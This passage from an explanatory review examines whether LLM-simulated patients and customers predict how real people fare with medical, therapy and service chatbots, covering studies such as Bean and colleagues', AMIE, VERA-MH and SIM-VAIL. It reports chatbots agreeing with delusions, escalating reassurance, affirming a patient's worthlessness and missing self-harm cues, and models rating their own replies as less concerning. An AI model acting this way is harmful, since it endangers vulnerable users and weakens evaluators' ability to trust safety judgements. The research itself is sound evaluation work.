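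The researchers then repeated the test in two ways without people. They gave each chatbot the full text of a scenario and asked it for the answers directly. They also had GPT-4o play the patient, talk to the chatbot and then answer the questions. They ran this simulation ten times for each pair of scenario and chatbot, which made 300 conversations.

| | Chatbot given the full scenario | LLM patients using a chatbot | People using a chatbot |
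|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

Having to hold a conversation considerably reduced people's accuracy but not that of the LLM patients, who chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbots did when given the whole scenario. People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition (the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high). Across all four groups, people chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with 57% for the LLM patients. A developer who compared those two figures would have expected the chatbots to help.

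### Where the human conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues searched the transcripts for the names of conditions and found that the chatbots had mentioned a relevant one in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. The chatbots managed 94.9% when given the full scenario, so some of the drop happened because they never got the information they needed or misread what they got. A larger drop came afterwards, when only about a third of people gave a relevant condition in their answers.

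The researchers also read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added symptoms later. Someone playing a patient with gallstones, for example, never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Leaving out a small detail could change the advice a person received. Two people whose scenario was a bleed around the brain sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

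The chatbots also made mistakes. Some focused on a single phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. Others gave a correct suggestion and then wrong ones when the person added more detail. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct, and people listed 1.33 in their answers, 39% of them correct. People were therefore barely better than chance at picking the right suggestion. Several people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else.

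Expert review can miss cases where the chatbot gives a correct answer but the person doesn't take it up. The chatbot named a relevant condition in about two thirds of these transcripts, and a clinician reading them could fairly have given it credit. Yet only half as many people identified one themselves. This difference is close to a direct measurement of what expert review misses, although a careful clinician might also have marked the chatbot down for burying the right answer among wrong ones.

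LLM patients seem to have lost much less at this stage. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge, but that instruction doesn't remove the medical information it learned in training. When given three suggested conditions, GPT-4o can probably identify the one that fits the symptoms, which the volunteers could not do.

### Did the LLM patients predict which cases people would find hard?

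A simulated test whose scores are too high could still be useful if it showed which cases cause trouble. To check this, Bean and colleagues plotted people's scores against LLM patients' scores on the ten scenarios for each chatbot and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that when LLM patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher, on average. A slope of 0 would mean that the LLM patients' scores gave no information about people's. The table shows the slopes with 95% margins of error.

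| Chatbot | Choosing a course of action | Naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Every slope is well below 1, even at the upper end of its margin of error. For naming conditions, all three slopes are consistent with no relationship.

The LLM patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten LLM patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Ten real people given the same scenario and chatbot would usually split. Running the same persona ten times therefore added very little, and the 300 conversations contain little more information than 30 would have.

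Bean and colleagues call the simulated scores only weakly predictive of people's choices. That is right about the size of the scores but perhaps too harsh about their order. Because nearly all the simulated scores were 0 or 100, a slope of 0.33 means that people scored about 33 points higher on scenarios that LLM patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. We can estimate the correlation from the published margins. With n scenarios and t equal to the slope divided by its standard error,

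r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

For GPT-4o, the standard error is 0.25/2.31, or 0.108, where 2.31 is the multiplier for a 95% margin with ten points. That makes t about 3.04, and the correlation r is t/√(t² + 8), or 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.63 for Llama 3 and 0.39 for Command R+. For naming conditions, the correlation is about zero for two chatbots and −0.43 for Llama 3.

These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only ten scenarios. They suggest that results with LLM patients roughly predicted which scenarios people would handle badly when choosing what to do, but not when naming the illness. In principle, a developer could use the slope between simulated and real scores to correct the simulated ones, but the slope here is too uncertain for that. The study also can't show whether LLM patients would rank chatbots correctly, because people chose an action about equally well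 with all three.

### How far to trust this result

The volunteers were simulating patients too, so the study compared two ways of playing a vignette. They weren't ill, they read about their symptoms on a screen, and they were paid £2.25. Someone who really has gallstones doesn't need to remember where it hurts and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be in pain, frightened or embarrassed. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out urgency and stress. The gap between LLM patients and real ones could be smaller or larger than the one they measured.

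Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting people with their own medical questions. Participants in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) used a chatbot to prepare for their next appointment.

The scoring may also exaggerate the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched the doctors' list, so longer lists had a better chance. People named 1.33 conditions on average, and a chatbot asked directly may well name more. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between people with a chatbot and the control group, because the researchers scored both groups' answers in the same way.

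The simulator was also simple. A single paragraph told GPT-4o to act as a patient, use plain language, invent no symptoms and keep its messages fairly short. It did not give the simulated patients changing moods, facts to hold back or different personalities. A more elaborate simulator might have matched the volunteers more closely, so the study is strong evidence against this kind of LLM patient but weaker evidence against the best current ones.

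Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on performance but doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically help users. A newer chatbot should be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would reduce the losses early in the conversation, but it is less clear that people would be better at acting on its answer.

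*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) examines the first of these problems with more recent models. Doctors wrote four cases in which the first messages are incomplete, misspelled and make the trouble sound harmless, and the danger becomes clear only over later turns. This is a good test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, but because the messages are scripted, it can't show what a person would do with the advice.

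*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) uses transcripts from Bean and colleagues' study. Two raters scored the longest conversations from two of the ten scenarios for qualities such as sensitivity, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies or how well the volunteer had done. Comparing scores like these with the volunteers' decisions across all ten would measure the review gap directly.

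### Customers who are easier than people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which appeared a month after Bean and colleagues' paper, is probably the largest comparison outside medicine. It uses τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight, while following the company's rules. A program then checks whether the company's database ended up as it should. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people do it across 165 tasks. They compared these people with 31 LLM simulators on the same tasks and with the same agent.

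The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with one of them. One pair of conversations about returning an air purifier shows why. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account. The person later couldn't say which order it was, and the task took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

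The agent did worse with four simulators built specially to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, than with real people. The researchers don't think greater realism explains the difference. These small models had trouble following complicated instructions and scored poorly on overall resemblance to people.

With some simulators, the agent's success rate was close to its rate with people, even though the simulators didn't behave much like people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from its rate with people. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the rates differed by about 10 points on average, compared with about 8 points between separate groups of people. So a simulated customer can be too polite and too forthcoming and still produce nearly the right success rate, at least for tasks with a definite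 goal.

However, the success rate is a doubtful measure of service. In 71% of the conversations the program recorded as failures, the people who had played the customers thought the agent had succeeded. In a third of those it recorded as successes, they thought the task had failed or been only partly completed. Having a language model rate the conversations didn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 1.1 points on a question with only three possible answers.

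The 451 people were role-playing, like Bean and colleagues' volunteers, and the researchers warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. They also used a language model to discard conversations with poor role-playing. Real companies can't discard customers who explain themselves poorly, so the true gap may be wider than the study found.

In Bean and colleagues' study, results with simulated users differed from results with real users by about 26 points on naming medical conditions, compared with at most 14 points on τ-bench. The gap may be larger in the medical study because users had to understand the advice and decide what to do with it, while on τ-bench the agent changes the booking itself. If this explanation is right, therapy should be closer to the medical case, because patients have to carry out the plan themselves after the conversation ends. The two studies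 differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

### Google's AMIE, from actors to a clinic

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a Google chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses. In earlier tests with trained actors, it did as well as primary care doctors, and better in some respects. Its developers also used patients simulated by LLMs to refine the version they planned to use in a clinic.

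Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. The doctor who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary beforehand. The researchers analysed the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The study had no control group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

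| Result with actors | Result with real patients |
|---|---|
| AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were better than doctors' | No significant difference in overall quality, and doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective |
| Doctors rated AMIE's conversations highly | They rated them even more highly |
| The actors rated AMIE's conversations highly | Most patients' ratings were favourable, but lower than the actors' |
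| The actors trusted AMIE | Fewer than half of patients thought it honest or expected it to keep their information confidential |

Experts rated the system at least as highly with real patients as with actors, and if anything higher. But the clinic version ran on a newer model than the one in the earlier tests, which may explain the improvement.

The fall in patients' ratings is more striking because the newer model should have pleased patients more. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect a basic limit of tests with actors. This seems especially likely for trust, because an actor loses nothing if an invented medical history leaks, while a patient has to type in a real one.

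Doctors also rated the same conversations higher than patients did on all four points that both groups assessed, including whether AMIE had shown empathy and understood the patient's concerns. In the study of anxious young people in therapy, observers' ratings had been a similarly poor guide to patients' own.

AMIE outperformed doctors in the actor studies but not in the clinic, which is harder to interpret. In the actor studies, the doctors had to type to their patients, which few doctors normally do. In the clinic, they could examine patients and read their medical records and AMIE's transcript. The actor studies may therefore have measured AMIE accurately but underestimated the doctors.

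AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first choice was right for 55. The researchers determined the final diagnosis from eight weeks of each patient's records. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so they relied on a clinician's judgement. The doctor in charge had usually received AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 57% of the cases where doctors reviewed the chat, they thought it had changed what they did. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses the researchers used to assess it. Cases played by actors avoid this problem because their writers choose the diagnosis in advance.

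Real patients raised issues that would appear in a simulated case only if its author thought of them. Two had to leave the study during the chat because one wanted to discuss pregnancy and the other mental health, rather than the reason for the visit in their records, and the study excluded both topics. The researchers left out mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them in simulation, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. So the study is encouraging about ordinary medical complaints, but it provides no direct evidence about people in distress.

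### A therapy chatbot with real people

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, gave 65 young adults one session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the participants were university students with mild to moderate distress, such as occasional worrying, perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. The researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed mental disorder. The participants were not patients, but they talked about their own problems, unlike the volunteers on τ-bench and in Bean and colleagues' study.

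Each student spent 30 minutes with the chatbot and exchanged 49 messages with it on average. A second language model tracked the time and the conversation and signaled to the chatbot when to move on, for example from understanding the problem to trying a technique. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which runs from 0 to 66, with 40 as the minimum for competent therapy.

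The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions, and its adjusted average was 38.1. Human therapists averaged 40.3 across 18 earlier studies that the researchers combined. The chatbot was about 0.3 standard deviations below the therapists overall. Against the six highest-quality studies, the difference was 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The therapists in the earlier studies had different patients and raters, and the raters in the new study knew they were reading a chatbot's work, so these scores don't show whether the chatbot is as competent as a therapist.

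The chatbot appeared to do worse with real people than Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot did with LLM patients, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the patients. The two chatbots delivered different treatments, and the researchers rated them on different scales with different thresholds. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot averaged above the satisfactory mark on 13 of 14 components, while the one tested with real people fell short of the competence threshold in more than half its sessions. We would expect such a gap if LLM patients are too easy, but measuring their effect would require rating one chatbot on one scale with both kinds of user.

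The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is more informative, because it depends less on where each scale puts its threshold. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot scored better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but it had trouble identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own insights and adapting its techniques to their needs. The clinicians who read Kuhlmeier and colleagues' transcripts described much the same pattern. They found that the AI communicated clearly but used little judgement about what the patient proposed.

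Clinicians found the LLM patients too easy and not very authentic, but these patients still exposed a weakness that a different chatbot later showed with real people. This may be because the weakness is common to current chatbots and almost any test would reveal it. The results don't show whether simulated patients would expose faults that appear only when a patient is hostile, evasive or very ill, because neither group of researchers had patients like that.

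## Can simulated sessions show that a tool is safe?

When a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a simulated patient, its developers have found a fault they can try to fix, but they learn much less when it gives none, because real patients may say things the simulated ones never did. Steenstra and colleagues rely on this asymmetry in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. They argue that a chatbot that goes along with a simulated patient's delusion could do the same with a real patient, so the failure is a reason to hold the chatbot back even if the simulation was imperfect.

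A simulated session can show that a tool is unsafe only if a real person could plausibly send the messages and clinicians agree that the reply is harmful. Two language models talking to each other can produce exchanges that no patient would have, and the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

### What a clean record rules out

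Suppose a tool fails in a fraction p of sessions. The chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than p, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so p is the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disaster with a particular operation. The rule works well when n is above 30, but the table uses the exact formula.

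| Independent sessions without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures that would mean in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 48 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Even if a chatbot has no failures in 48 sessions, the number in Kuhlmeier and colleagues' study, it could still be failing in one session out of 16. LLM patients make larger tests affordable. At the 5 to 15 US cents per session that Sabour and colleagues reported, 3,000 sessions would cost $150 to $450 in model fees. But the upper limit on the failure rate applies only to patients like those simulated, and there are often fewer independent sessions than the total suggests.

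Simulated sessions are evidence of safety only if the tool could have failed in them. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot never had to use its crisis procedure, so its 48 sessions without a failure set no upper limit on how often that procedure would fail. The same rule applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If 16 of the 48 patients are severely depressed and the tool fails with none of them, its failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 17%.

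The sessions also have to be independent, and Bean and colleagues' repeated runs of the same persona were not. If a tester runs ten personas 30 times each and the result depends almost entirely on the persona, the amount of evidence is closer to what ten independent sessions would give than to what 300 would, so the bound is closer to 26% than to 1%.

The same caution applies to real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of the researchers. Clinicians read a random sample of 600. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in all six. The researchers put the upper bound on missed cases at 0.5% of conversations. That is right for conversations in general, but 594 of the 600 contained no suicidal thoughts or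 self-harm. For people who do raise them, six successes out of six still allow a failure rate as high as 39%.

The full audit is more informative about these people. Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations that a separate safety program had missed. In three of those conversations, all about self-harm, the chatbot offered no crisis resources.

Since only 1% of the random sample raised the subject, an auditor would have to read about 10,000 real conversations to find 100 that test the chatbot's response. Simulated patients can raise it every time, but they use only the wording that persona writers and language models come up with. One Ash user set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and later used only the code. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly, but the safety program did not detect it.

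A clean record may also mean that the test is too easy. Stamatis and colleagues ran four published safety tests on Ash and several general-purpose models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so neither can distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

### VERA-MH and patients at risk of suicide

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Language models play people at different levels of risk, and a language-model judge rates the chatbot's behaviour. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's ratings of 90 conversations with clinicians' ratings. The conversations used ten personas, three models playing the patient, and three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about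 it, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI.

The chatbots almost always noticed the risk but often didn't ask about it. When clinicians rated how the chatbots asked about risk, they saw a high potential for harm in 53% of ratings because the chatbot never found out whether the person was thinking about suicide or in danger.

VERA-MH's clinicians agreed much more closely than the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, though the two studies used different statistics. The VERA-MH clinicians used a form with 30 defined items, trained together and received feedback between batches. But when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating, "best practice", and the worst, "high potential for harm". One harmful item puts the whole rating in the worst category, so a small disagreement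 can change the rating a lot.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, and rated the conversations as part of their jobs. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the company's shared procedures and culture may have raised the agreement. Nobody has yet shown that outside clinicians would agree as closely with one another or with the judge.

Four LLM judges agreed with the clinicians' majority ratings at 0.77 to 0.82, but they missed 15% to 23% of the cases in which the majority saw a high potential for harm. A record with no detected failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety. If a judge detects a share s of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n), where n is the number of sessions. With s at 0.8, the true rate could still be as high as about 8% after 48 sessions with no detected failure.

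The clinicians also rated the patients without being told what the personas specified. Bentley and colleagues left out the answers of one clinician who had helped write the personas. The clinicians' risk ratings matched the persona 71.6% of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they rated the risk lower than intended. Their ratings of how openly the patient disclosed suicidal thoughts matched only 36.5% of the time. Picking one of the three levels at random would match 33% of the time, so there is little sign that the instructions about disclosure worked.

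This matters because a chatbot is most likely to miss people who only hint at suicide. A developer might report that a chatbot handled every low-disclosure patient well, when some of those patients had stated their intentions plainly. It would be safer to sort the conversations by what clinicians saw in them than by what the personas specified. The judge also seemed to agree with clinicians more when patients were at imminent risk or disclosed a lot, though the groups were small. If that pattern holds, the judge would be least reliable for the patients a chatbot is most likely to miss.

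On average, the clinicians rated the simulated patients 3.43 out of 5 for realistic presentation and 2.89 for realistic communication. They often complained that the patients repeated themselves, and the researchers have since changed the simulator to reduce the repetition.

### SIM-VAIL and replies that get worse over a conversation

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit built to look for a wider range of harm. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance, agreement with a belief or approval of a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots,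 for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another Claude model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Concerning behaviour was widespread, and it was worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and with those who wanted to glorify their condition or depend on the chatbot. Scores for concerning behaviour were much lower when the simulated user had the same goals but was mentally healthy. Newer versions of most chatbots did better than older ones, but xAI's Grok did not improve.

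The chatbot's replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues think that replies that are supportive in isolation can do harm when repeated, because agreement strengthens a false belief and reassurance increases the need for more. When they replaced the first seriously concerning reply in 482 conversations with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five more turns. In a separate experiment, they made the user's preceding message calmer instead, and the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. Failure rates therefore depend heavily on how patients word their messages, and LLM patients word theirs differently from real patients.

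The scores don't show how often real users encounter safety failures, because the researchers instructed the simulated user to steer the chatbot towards one, which ordinary users aren't trying to do. They call their results a "risk floor", meaning that the real range of problems may be wider. This makes sense for the kinds of failure, but not for how often they happen, which could be lower in ordinary use.

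Scores also depended partly on which models did the testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, 1.02, when Claude models played the user and judged the replies. When OpenAI's GPT-5 did both jobs, the score rose to 1.9, which was still better than the next chatbot's 3.02 in the original audit. In a separate check, models judging their own replies rated them less concerning than other judges did.

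Twenty-seven doctors rated the realism of 375 exchanges, each a single user message and the chatbot's reply, by whether they could imagine a real person saying this to a chatbot. The average score was 4.15 out of 5, and the doctors called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. The score supports the plausibility of single messages, but not of whole conversations or patients.

None of the doctors reported a mental health specialty. Six were general practitioners or family doctors, three were non-specialists, one was an anaesthetist, and 17 gave no specialty. Their lack of psychiatric experience may partly explain why their realism ratings were higher than those of VERA-MH's mental health clinicians, who also read whole conversations. The doctors also rated how concerning each reply was, and these ratings correlated at only 0.41 with one another and 0.49 with the LLM judge's. A psychiatrist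 on the research team agreed with the judge more closely, but he had helped to write the user profiles.

The researchers added the doctors' ratings after the journal's editor asked for broader human validation. According to the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer had objected that the study relied entirely on simulated conversations and automated scores. Another noted that people in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, far more than ten turns. This reviewer also noted that the researchers had tested the underlying models directly, without the consumer products' memory and other features. Those features could make a real product safer or less safe than the model tested.

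A third reviewer questioned whether some of the behaviour was harmful at all. Validating patients' emotions and reassuring them that unusual experiences are normal are basic parts of good therapy for psychosis, though agreeing with a delusion is not. Weilnhammer and colleagues replied by distinguishing clear failures, such as enabling self-harm, from behaviour whose meaning depends on context. A single transcript is much stronger evidence of a clear failure than of harm in behaviour that depends on context.

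### Can an LLM patient show harm that builds up?

Some harm appears only after a session ends, when a patient loses hope or stops coming. Steenstra and colleagues argue that human role-players, known as standardised patients, cannot reveal this harm because the conversation doesn't truly affect them. Someone playing a patient with a drinking problem, for example, won't relapse after a bad session. Steenstra and colleagues also note that no study has shown that tests with standardised patients can detect or predict harm caused by treatment.

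Their alternative is a simulated patient whose condition changes over four weekly sessions of counselling for alcohol problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays 15 personas based on types of drinker found in a national survey. It tracks ten psychological states, such as hopelessness, craving and confidence in being able to abstain, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each message from the therapist, the model infers how the patient would react, updates the states and then writes a reply. After the session, it writes a journal of the patient's week and selects any adverse events that occurred, from a relapse to suicide, and the next session starts from that point.

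But an LLM patient can't be harmed either. When its hopelessness score rises from 4 to 5, the model has predicted that a person like this would feel more hopeless. A human role-player could make the same kind of prediction if testers asked for one, but an LLM patient can make and record one after every message, across hundreds of sessions. A simulated decline is useful evidence only if those predictions are accurate.

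Steenstra and colleagues tested four AI therapists, a deliberately harmful AI, and a US government booklet about drinking, each with 30 simulated patients. Every patient of the harmful AI dropped out after one session, so the simulation can at least detect gross malpractice. The table shows totals for the four AI therapists and the booklet over at most four weeks.

| What the patient used | Adverse events between sessions | Suicides | Severe psychological crises in sessions |
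|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with minimal instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini with counselling instructions | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT with counselling instructions | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

These figures can't be realistic as absolute rates. Thirteen of the 150 patients died by suicide, nearly 9% within a month, far more than anyone would expect among people seeking help with drinking. The booklet results show the problem even more clearly. Patients who read it had about 16 adverse events each, more than twice as many as those who talked to ChatGPT with minimal instructions. It is much more likely that the simulated patients get worse by default than that an ordinary health booklet does this much damage. The instruction to select plausible adverse events for each week may be part of the reason.

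Nine reviewers who knew about addiction treatment, three of them graduate students, nonetheless found the simulated patients' weeks convincing. They rated the journals and adverse events 4.27 out of 5, the highest of their eight ratings. But each reviewer saw only three or four patients, too few to notice that the patients as a group were impossible.

The ranking of the therapists could still be right if the default decline affects them all equally, but counts like these can mislead. The harmful AI had fewer self-harm crises than the therapeutic chatbots, probably because its patients left before they could have one. A tool can therefore look safer because it drives people away. ChatGPT also had more adverse events with counselling instructions than without them. The researchers suggest that playing a therapist may weaken a model's general safety training, but the simulated patient may also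 have reacted to the counselling style in a way that real people wouldn't.

The researchers checked whether 30 patients per therapist were enough by repeatedly resampling their data to see when each result became stable. For events that never happened, the results were stable from the first patient, because resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros. But a true rate of almost 10% could still produce no events in 30 patients. The researchers say that their check can't prove an AI safe or rule out rare failures.

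The transcripts are better evidence than the counts. In one case, the Character.AI therapist kept building on a simulated patient's bleak images of being worthless and eventually agreed with them. A clinician can recognise this as harmful without believing the model's account of the suicide that followed. A real conversation might not go that way, though, since one reviewer described another session as two AIs stuck in a loop over a metaphor. A tester could settle this by having clinicians judge whether the patient's messages are plausible, separately from judging the chatbot's replies.

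*SimAI* (2026) describes a newer simulator that links a patient's thoughts, emotions, behaviour and bodily sensations in a network, and activates different parts of it as the conversation changes. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed its simulated patients and rated them more authentic than those from the comparison simulators. The paper also reports safety failures in prolonged conversations with vulnerable users.

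Longer simulations should reveal more of the harm that builds up slowly, but the simulated patients may also become less reliable. Steenstra and colleagues warn that over many sessions a simulated patient may drift from its persona towards the agreeable manner of the underlying model. The patient might then seem to recover, or stop objecting to bad advice, for reasons unrelated to the therapy.

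## When do conclusions carry over to real therapy, and how can the gap be measured?

The more a conclusion depends on what happens to the person reading the chatbot's messages, rather than on what the chatbot writes, the less a simulated patient can support it. The six conclusions below are ones researchers might draw from a test like Kuhlmeier and colleagues', starting with the one most likely to hold for real patients.

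### From an omitted step to a recovered patient

The safest conclusion to carry over to real therapy is that Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot sometimes fails to explain positive reinforcement, a step in the treatment. Whether it gives this explanation depends mainly on its instructions and the underlying model, which stay the same with real patients. The chatbot fell short on this step in 21 of 48 sessions with mostly cooperative simulated patients, so it would be surprising if it always succeeded with less cooperative teenagers. Concluding that it reliably covers every step would be much less safe, because the simulated patients' cooperation helped it.

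A finding that version B follows the protocol better than version A often carries over too, especially if the improvement doesn't depend on how the patient behaves. A better explanation of reinforcement should be better for anyone who reads it. A new rule for bringing patients back to the plan is harder to judge, because it makes no difference with patients who never stray from it. The comparison is also less reliable if the developers improved B using the same LLM patients. Even if B follows the protocol better, it may not help people more, since adherence is only weakly linked to outcomes in therapy for children and adolescents.

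A test can show whether a chatbot handles resistance only if the simulated patients resist. If the chatbot gives in to a mildly sceptical simulated patient, it will probably give in to a real one, but success with such a patient shows little about how it would handle real resistance. Real patients also resist in ways that LLM patients rarely do, such as by closing the app. As with suicide risk, testers should judge how much resistance the chatbot faced from what clinicians see in the transcripts, not from what the personas specify.

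A claim that patients feel an alliance with the chatbot is weaker still, because a simulated patient has no feelings to report. A clinician can judge whether the chatbot was warm, but in the study of anxious young people, observers' ratings were a poor guide to the patients' own. Even actors, who have some reaction to the conversation, trusted Google's AMIE more than patients did.

Whether patients come back depends on things outside the conversation, such as whether they remember the app, have a free evening or feel embarrassed about skipping a walk. A simulator can include a rule for when its patients leave, but its results then depend on that rule.

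The least safe conclusion to draw from simulated patients is that symptoms will improve. Real patients have to return, do what they planned, and respond to the treatment, and researchers need to know how much they would have improved without it. LLM patients tend to cheer up within a few messages, so their improvement is not evidence of any of this.

### Precautions that make a simulated test more informative

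Testers can remove some known sources of error. The table shows what each precaution is for and what it leaves unsolved.

| Precaution | What can go wrong without it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Personas drawn from real patients' records | Every patient has the textbook symptoms | Records contain little about how a person talks |
| Different models for the patient and the tool | Two copies of one model understand each other too easily | Most models share habits such as politeness |
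| Several runs of each persona | A lucky or unlucky session decides the result | Extra runs don't replace extra personas |
| Resistant and low-disclosure patients | The chatbot never has to persuade anyone or ask twice | An instruction to resist may produce little resistance |
| Scripted crises | The chatbot never uses its crisis procedure | A script contains only the wording its author thought of |
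| Several raters for each session | One strict or lenient clinician decides the score | Raters may share a mistaken idea of good therapy |
| Ratings of some real sessions on the same scale | Nobody knows how large the simulation gap is | The ratings may not match patients' outcomes |

The first six precautions should narrow the simulation gap, but only the last one measures it, by comparing real and simulated sessions. The same clinicians should rate both kinds of session without knowing which is which.

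A simulator based on the All of Us Research Program, a national study of Americans' health, uses several of these precautions. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a chatbot that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. The researchers started with the health records of 58,446 people with major depression. For each simulated patient, a program picked an age and gender, then added diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Each patient had about eight facts, compared with nearly 99 in a typical record. On average, just over a third of a patient's facts help predict how people respond to antidepressants.

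The researchers also varied how the patients talked. Some had limited health literacy, meaning trouble understanding and using medical information, and others had functional or proficient literacy. Two other styles imitated depression and severe anxiety about illness. Patients could also be cooperative, distracted or hostile. The researchers generated 500 conversations from 60 profiles.

The chatbot had to match what each patient said to a standard medical term. Its first choice was correct for 47.6% of facts from patients with limited health literacy, 69.6% from those with functional literacy and 81.9% from those with proficient literacy. This makes sense because "my morning pill for my nerves" is harder to interpret than "20 mg of fluoxetine". The chatbot's recommendations were also less accurate for patients with limited literacy.

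The direction of this result should hold for real patients, because the illnesses were the same in every group, so most of the simulator's errors cancel out, and real people do talk about their pills this way. The size of the difference is less certain. Simulated patients with limited literacy wrote 34 words per reply, almost as many as the proficient ones (39), so the chatbot may do even worse with real patients who reply in four words.

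The hostile patients were less convincing as a test because their tone evidently didn't make them withhold information. They insulted the chatbot but stayed on topic as closely as the cooperative ones, and they mentioned more medical facts (1,095 compared with 952).

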